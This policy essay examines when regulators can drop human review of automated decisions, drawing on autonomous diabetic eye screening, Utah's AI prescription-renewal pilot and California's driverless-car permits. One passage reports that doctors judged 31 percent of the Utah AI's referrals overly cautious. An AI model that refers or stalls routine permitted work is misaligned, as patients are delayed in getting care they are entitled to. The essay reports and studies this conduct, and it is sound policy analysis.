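Strict liability would make the deployer pay for harmful errors even if nobody had been careless. A bank couldn't avoid liability by blaming its clerk, so it would have a reason to fix the model or the review, whichever was cheaper. The EU has moved only partway towards this. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, as Bauer notes, but member states must put a revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The revised directive requires companies to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. However, it mainly makes manufacturers liable, and for harms such as injury and property damage rather than a refused loan. No form of liability can work if nobody discovers the error, and usually nobody does when a bank turns away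 someone who would have repaid.

A named executive usually has more control than a reviewer, so blaming the executive is less likely to create a moral crumple zone. Britain has at least one precedent, though it didn't involve AI. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB bank, £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer system, after finding that he hadn't done enough to make sure a supplier was ready. A regulator can therefore hold a manager personally answerable for software, but one fine isn't enough evidence that doing so makes managers more careful.

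The experimental evidence on giving reasons is better, at least for perceived fairness. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people in Germany about decisions on moving an asylum seeker, allocating a nursery place and admitting a student. Some participants saw no reasons, some saw only a reference to the applicable regulations or a general rule, and others saw how the rule applied to the particular case. Case-specific reasons raised fairness ratings most and largely closed the gap between human and automated decisions.

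But the researchers wrote those reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that people can tell true reasons from invented ones, which Tasioulas calls fool's gold. Another advantage of specific reasons is that people can check them. Cigna's second letter to van Terheyden gave a specific reason, and any reader could see what was wrong with it.

A right to appeal to a human gives people a hearing and can correct errors, but only for those who use it. KFF, a health policy research organisation, studied requests for advance approval of treatment in Medicare Advantage, the private version of America's public insurance for older people. In 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed more than 80 percent of the denials appealed. These figures cover all denials, whether or not software was involved. People probably appeal their strongest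 cases, so the reversal rate doesn't mean that most denials are wrong. But many people with good cases may never appeal.

A regulator could find some of those cases by having independent doctors review a random sample of unappealed denials. If 10 percent of 300,000 denials were wrong, a sample of 1,000 would include about 100 wrong denials, enough to estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points. The regulator could then make the insurer reopen the kinds of claims where the errors were concentrated, including claims from patients who had never complained.

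## Rules that already lift the human requirement on evidence

Some regulators already let a company remove the human, but only after it provides evidence that its software is safe enough. American device rules allow this for eye screening, California allows it for driverless cars, and Utah is trying it with repeat prescriptions. All three check whether the software is good enough alone, not how much a human adds, so software can pass even if a human would still improve the results.

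### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Regular screening prevents most of this blindness, but many patients aren't screened, partly because there are too few eye specialists. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI in any medical specialty to work without a doctor reading the image, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Staff at a primary care office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether they show more than mild disease.

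A positive result sends the patient to a specialist, who can catch a false alarm. Nobody checks a negative result, even though the software's most dangerous error is to give one to someone who has the disease.

The company first had to pass a trial. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes how researchers set the pass marks in advance and enrolled 900 people with diabetes. They compared the software's answers with those of a specialist reading centre, which had better photographs and additional scans.

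| Measure | Pass mark | Result | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of diseased patients it detected) | 85 percent | 87.2 percent | 81.8 to 91.2 |
| Specificity (share of healthy patients it cleared) | 82.5 percent | 90.7 percent | 88.3 to 92.7 |

About 24 percent of the participants had the disease. Among 1,000 similar patients, the software would detect about 208 cases, miss 30, and send 71 people to a specialist unnecessarily. Specificity is comfortably above its mark, but sensitivity is less certain because its interval extends below 85 percent. A regulator who wanted more certainty could require the bottom of the interval to meet the mark, which would usually take a larger trial.

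The trial didn't test the software with a doctor checking its answers, so it can't show whether a doctor would have found some of the 30 missed cases. The FDA could still reasonably authorise the software, because many of these patients would realistically not have been examined without it. The manufacturer also accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional.

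Other autonomous devices followed, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. Each authorisation is narrow. According to Innolitics' *K221183* (2022), a copy of the FDA's record, AEYE-DS is authorised only for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and only with one model of camera. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the manufacturer, report three further studies of AEYE-DS with over 1,200 patients in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

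When the makers of IDx-DR wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one picture per eye instead of two, they ran a new study at eight clinics. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that the FDA advised on the study's design and that the researchers registered their plan publicly. They did so on 29 March 2023, almost four weeks after they began enrolling patients, which slightly weakens the protection registration offers.

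### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular rules while a company tests a product. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, and the service opened in January 2026. A patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle and answers questions about side effects and other medicines, and the AI checks a national pharmacy database. It can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

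Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) relaxes human review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone else | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

The agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. Press reports also describe the phases differently. Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, which would be more than 2,000 renewals if that means the nine or so classes on the agreement's drug list. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10 percent of cases,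 but the agreement requires a check of all of them.

Utah set more precise requirements for Legion, a company that renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the rate at which doctors agree with Legion's AI must exceed 98 percent for the first 250 requests and 99 percent for the next 1,000.

Neither sample is large enough to rule out rare but serious mistakes. If an AI made a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 renewals, the chance of seeing none would be 78 percent among the first 250 patients and 29 percent among all 1,250.

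### What the Utah doctors found

In May 2026 Utah published results from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the rest. They considered 31 percent of the referrals overly cautious. So doctors would have handled about 15 of every 100 requests differently, including about six that the AI recommended renewing and nine that it referred.

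A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals. This figure is flattering because the second check could only raise it. A second doctor might have questioned some of the renewals that the first approved, but nobody seems to have checked. The second doctors approved about two-thirds of the questioned renewals, well below the first doctors' overall rate of 91 percent. That suggests the first doctors weren't objecting at random, though the sample was small.

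Doctronic would have failed Legion's test with either figure. But Legion's pass mark may be too high for any system to meet honestly. According to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI about as often as they agreed with one another. If two careful doctors agree on 91 percent of renewals, even an AI as good as either of them will rarely reach 98 percent unless its reviewers stop judging independently.

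These results also don't show whether review helped patients. A doctor who asks for a blood test may prevent an injury or just delay a prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports that Doctronic rated the risk in cases where its AI and doctors disagreed, and rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate". The page also says nobody had reported a serious safety incident, outside testers had found weaknesses a malicious user might exploit, and there was no robust evidence of benefit yet.

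### Doctors' objections and the state's changes

Eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the programme. They had learned of it only after it opened. They argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer works, and that patients who miss these checks may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

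Officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the company had to show consistent safety before moving to the second phase. This answers the concern about the first phase, but the board also objected to what would come later.

Other doctors' groups shared the board's concerns. The AMA's chief executive had already objected in Fortune (2026). The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, later urged the board to press for strong safeguards and keep doctors in charge. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor, and that Doctronic's executives wouldn't say whether they had sought FDA permission.

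In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined in detail the complaint that the AI works without the patient's full medical record. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the AI with current practice. Covering doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill based on dispensing history. A full record would be better, but requiring one would hold the AI to a standard that many humans don't meet. The office therefore recommended encouraging patients to share their records rather than requiring them to.

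That comparison is fair for judging the AI against ordinary practice, but it sets a low bar, and the memorandum concedes that a full record matters most in long-term illness. The memorandum recommends more human involvement for the riskier drugs. It says Doctronic should stop renewing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and patients on certain blood thinners should see a doctor after about 90 days and then twice a year.

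The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a term stating that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and to stop capping damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. Doctronic had told regulators and the press that it held malpractice insurance for its AI, so its terms denied patients the protection it was advertising. According to the state's later slides, one drug has come off the list, the terms now clarify liability, and an independent evaluation has begun.

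Seven months after launch, Doctronic was still in the first phase. Utah has meanwhile widened the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) described pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI in October, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

### Driverless cars in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues three kinds of permit for self-driving cars. The first allows a company to test its cars on public roads with a trained safety driver who can take over. The second allows it to test them with nobody at the wheel, after it certifies that it has tested them in controlled conditions like those they will meet and that staff can communicate with each car remotely. The third allows the public to use the cars. A separate state commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge fares.

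Regulations that the department proposed in 2025 would require 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for ordinary cars. If human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, an ordinary driver would have about an 82 percent chance of covering 50,000 miles without one, so a clean test would prove little about safety.

Waymo, which runs the largest American driverless taxi service, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). This is strong evidence for letting the cars drive alone, but it doesn't measure what a safety driver would add. Over a distance in which human drivers would have 100 injury crashes, Waymo's cars would have 18. A safety driver might lower that to 10 by taking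 over in time, or raise it to 20 by sometimes grabbing the wheel when the car was about to avoid the crash itself.

Waymo published something closer to that comparison in 2020. In about 6 million miles in Arizona, nearly all with safety drivers, its cars made contact with another vehicle, person or object 18 times. Engineers also simulated what the cars would have done if the drivers had not taken over, and counted 29 more contacts. If the simulations were right, the drivers prevented well over half of the contacts, most of them minor. But Waymo's software has changed a lot since then, so a driver today may help much less.

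California can also withdraw permission to operate without a human driver. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, dragged a woman about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. Three weeks later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits but left its permit for testing with safety drivers, so its cars needed a human behind the wheel again.

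The state acted against Waymo before anyone was hurt. On 11 November 2026 it barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. The company then paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept its cars running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of them still without a fix.

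The restriction is consistent with the 82 percent figure, because a car can be much safer than people on average and still handle a closed freeway badly. California restricted only freeways, which kept most of the benefit while Waymo worked on the problem.

### Choices a rule has to make

Someone writing a similar rule for loans or benefits would first have to decide what to measure. Measuring accuracy against a trusted answer, as in eye screening, is better than measuring agreement with a reviewer, as in Utah. Walter's and Green's proposals would also test what the human contributes.

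A pass mark also reflects a judgment about whose losses matter. The eye trial set separate marks for missed disease and false alarms, so good results on one couldn't hide bad results on the other. Utah's memorandum takes into account people who go without their medicine, citing an estimate that links this to 125,000 American deaths a year. Those deaths should count, but faster renewals could prevent only some of them. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions, a share that includes people who can't afford the drug.

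Average results may also hide a group for whom the software works badly. About 29 percent of participants in the eye trial were African American. If the disease was as common among them as among the other participants, about 57 had it. With so few cases, an estimated sensitivity of 87 percent has a margin of error of about nine points, so the software could fall well short of the pass mark for this group without anyone noticing. A regulator could require trials to include a minimum number of people from each large group, or keep human review for groups too small to test.

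In a commentary on Utah's pilot, Michelle Mello warned of "scope creep", in which a company substantially alters a tool after regulators have accepted it. This is already a practical concern, because Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Doctors' agreement with the more cautious version would be poor evidence about a version tuned that way. A company could rerun a fixed set of hidden cases after each update and temporarily restore full review after a major one, since full retesting after every small correction would be impractical.

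The last choice is when to bring review back. Utah can cancel its agreement at any time, but the agreement doesn't bring the doctors back automatically. An automatic trigger needs a large enough sample to work. Suppose an agency checks 100 decisions a month and restores review if it finds four or more errors. If the software's error rate rose from 1 to 3 percent, the agency would miss the change in about 65 percent of months. Checking 400 decisions with a trigger of nine errors would reduce that to about 15 percent. Under either rule, the agency would restore review by mistake in about 2 percent of months when the error rate was still 1 percent. The agency would also need enough trained staff to resume reviewing, and they may have left by then.

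### Gaming the evidence

A company that wants to drop its reviewers can get good numbers in several ways without good software. If the regulator requires 98 percent agreement between doctors and the software, the company can reach it most easily by employing doctors who sign everything. So a rule meant to show whether review is necessary can reward rubber-stamping. An override quota would reward needless changes. In Utah, the doctors who produced the first results worked for Doctronic, which is why the independent evaluation matters.

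Testing on too many easy cases can also inflate an AI's score. Suppose an AI is right in 99 percent of easy cases and 90 percent of hard ones. If real cases are split evenly, it is right 94.5 percent of the time. If the company tests it on nine easy cases for every hard one, it scores 98.1 percent and passes. Sending hard cases to a human can be good practice, but the regulator should then approve the software only for the cases it still decides.

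A less obvious trick is to make it hard for reviewers to do their job well. A bank could give its clerks ten seconds per file, show that they add nothing, and ask for permission to remove them. The measurement would be accurate, but it would be weak evidence of what clerks could do with more time. A regulator should therefore require decent working conditions before accepting evidence that review doesn't help. An employer that wants to keep its reviewers could exaggerate how much they help by testing only the best ones or by filling the trial with errors that are easy to spot.

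The regulator, not the company, should pick the auditor and choose the cases at random from real work, and everyone should agree on the pass mark before seeing results. The regulator must also punish concealment. California's regulators said Cruise had withheld footage of its car dragging a woman, and Cruise later admitted to filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

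### Three rules and one inconclusive trial

Even an honest trial may be inconclusive, and the law must then specify what happens. Suppose an agency uses AI to decide 50,000 housing-benefit claims a year, and review by an official costs £20 per claim, or £1 million a year. The agency runs a trial in which officials review 2,000 claims and leave another 2,000 unreviewed. It finds 110 errors with review (5.5 percent) and 120 without it (6 percent).

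Review seems to prevent one error in every 200 claims. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.9 fewer errors per hundred claims to 0.9 more, so the officials might be helping a good deal or doing some harm. A legislature could have adopted any of three rules:

- always review;
- review unless evidence shows that it is useless;
- review only if evidence shows that it is useful.

The first two rules keep the officials, and the third removes them. The table shows how many errors the agency would then make each year, assuming the AI's own error rate is 6 percent.

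| Rule | If review prevents 1.9 errors per 100 | If it prevents 0.5 | If it adds 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always review | 2,050 | 2,750 | 3,450 |
| Review unless shown useless | 2,050 | 2,750 | 3,450 |
| Review only if shown useful | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Removing the officials could leave claimants and taxpayers with as many as 950 extra errors a year, while keeping the officials could add 450 errors and cost £1 million. The best estimate is that review prevents 250 errors, at £4,000 each. That is a waste of money if the typical error is a £50 overpayment, but it may be worth paying if the typical error leaves a family unable to pay the rent, even though the trial hasn't proved that review works. A rule that requires statistical proof doesn't account for how serious the errors are.

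The first two rules differ only once there is more evidence. Under the first, the agency must keep its officials even if a later trial shows that they do harm. The second needs a definition of "useless", because no trial can prove that an effect is exactly zero. The legislature could, for example, define review as useless if it prevents fewer than 0.5 errors per hundred claims, much as the Swedish mammography researchers decided in advance how much worse AI screening could be and still be acceptable.

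If review made no difference, the agency would need about 35,000 claims in each group for a good chance of proving that it was useless by this definition. If review prevented 0.5 errors per hundred claims, proving that it helped at all would take about the same number. Either trial would last about 17 months, and the default would apply in the meantime. Checking each of the officials' overrides could give an answer sooner, if someone could establish which claims were valid.

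The burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence. Under the second rule, an agency that wants to save £1 million a year has a reason to pay for a large trial. Under the third, the agency can save the money without running a trial, and the claimants who might benefit from review can't run one themselves. The agency could even deliberately run a small trial, find nothing conclusive and dismiss its officials. A legislature that preferred the third rule could prevent this by setting a minimum trial size and requiring review of claims outside the trial until it was finished.
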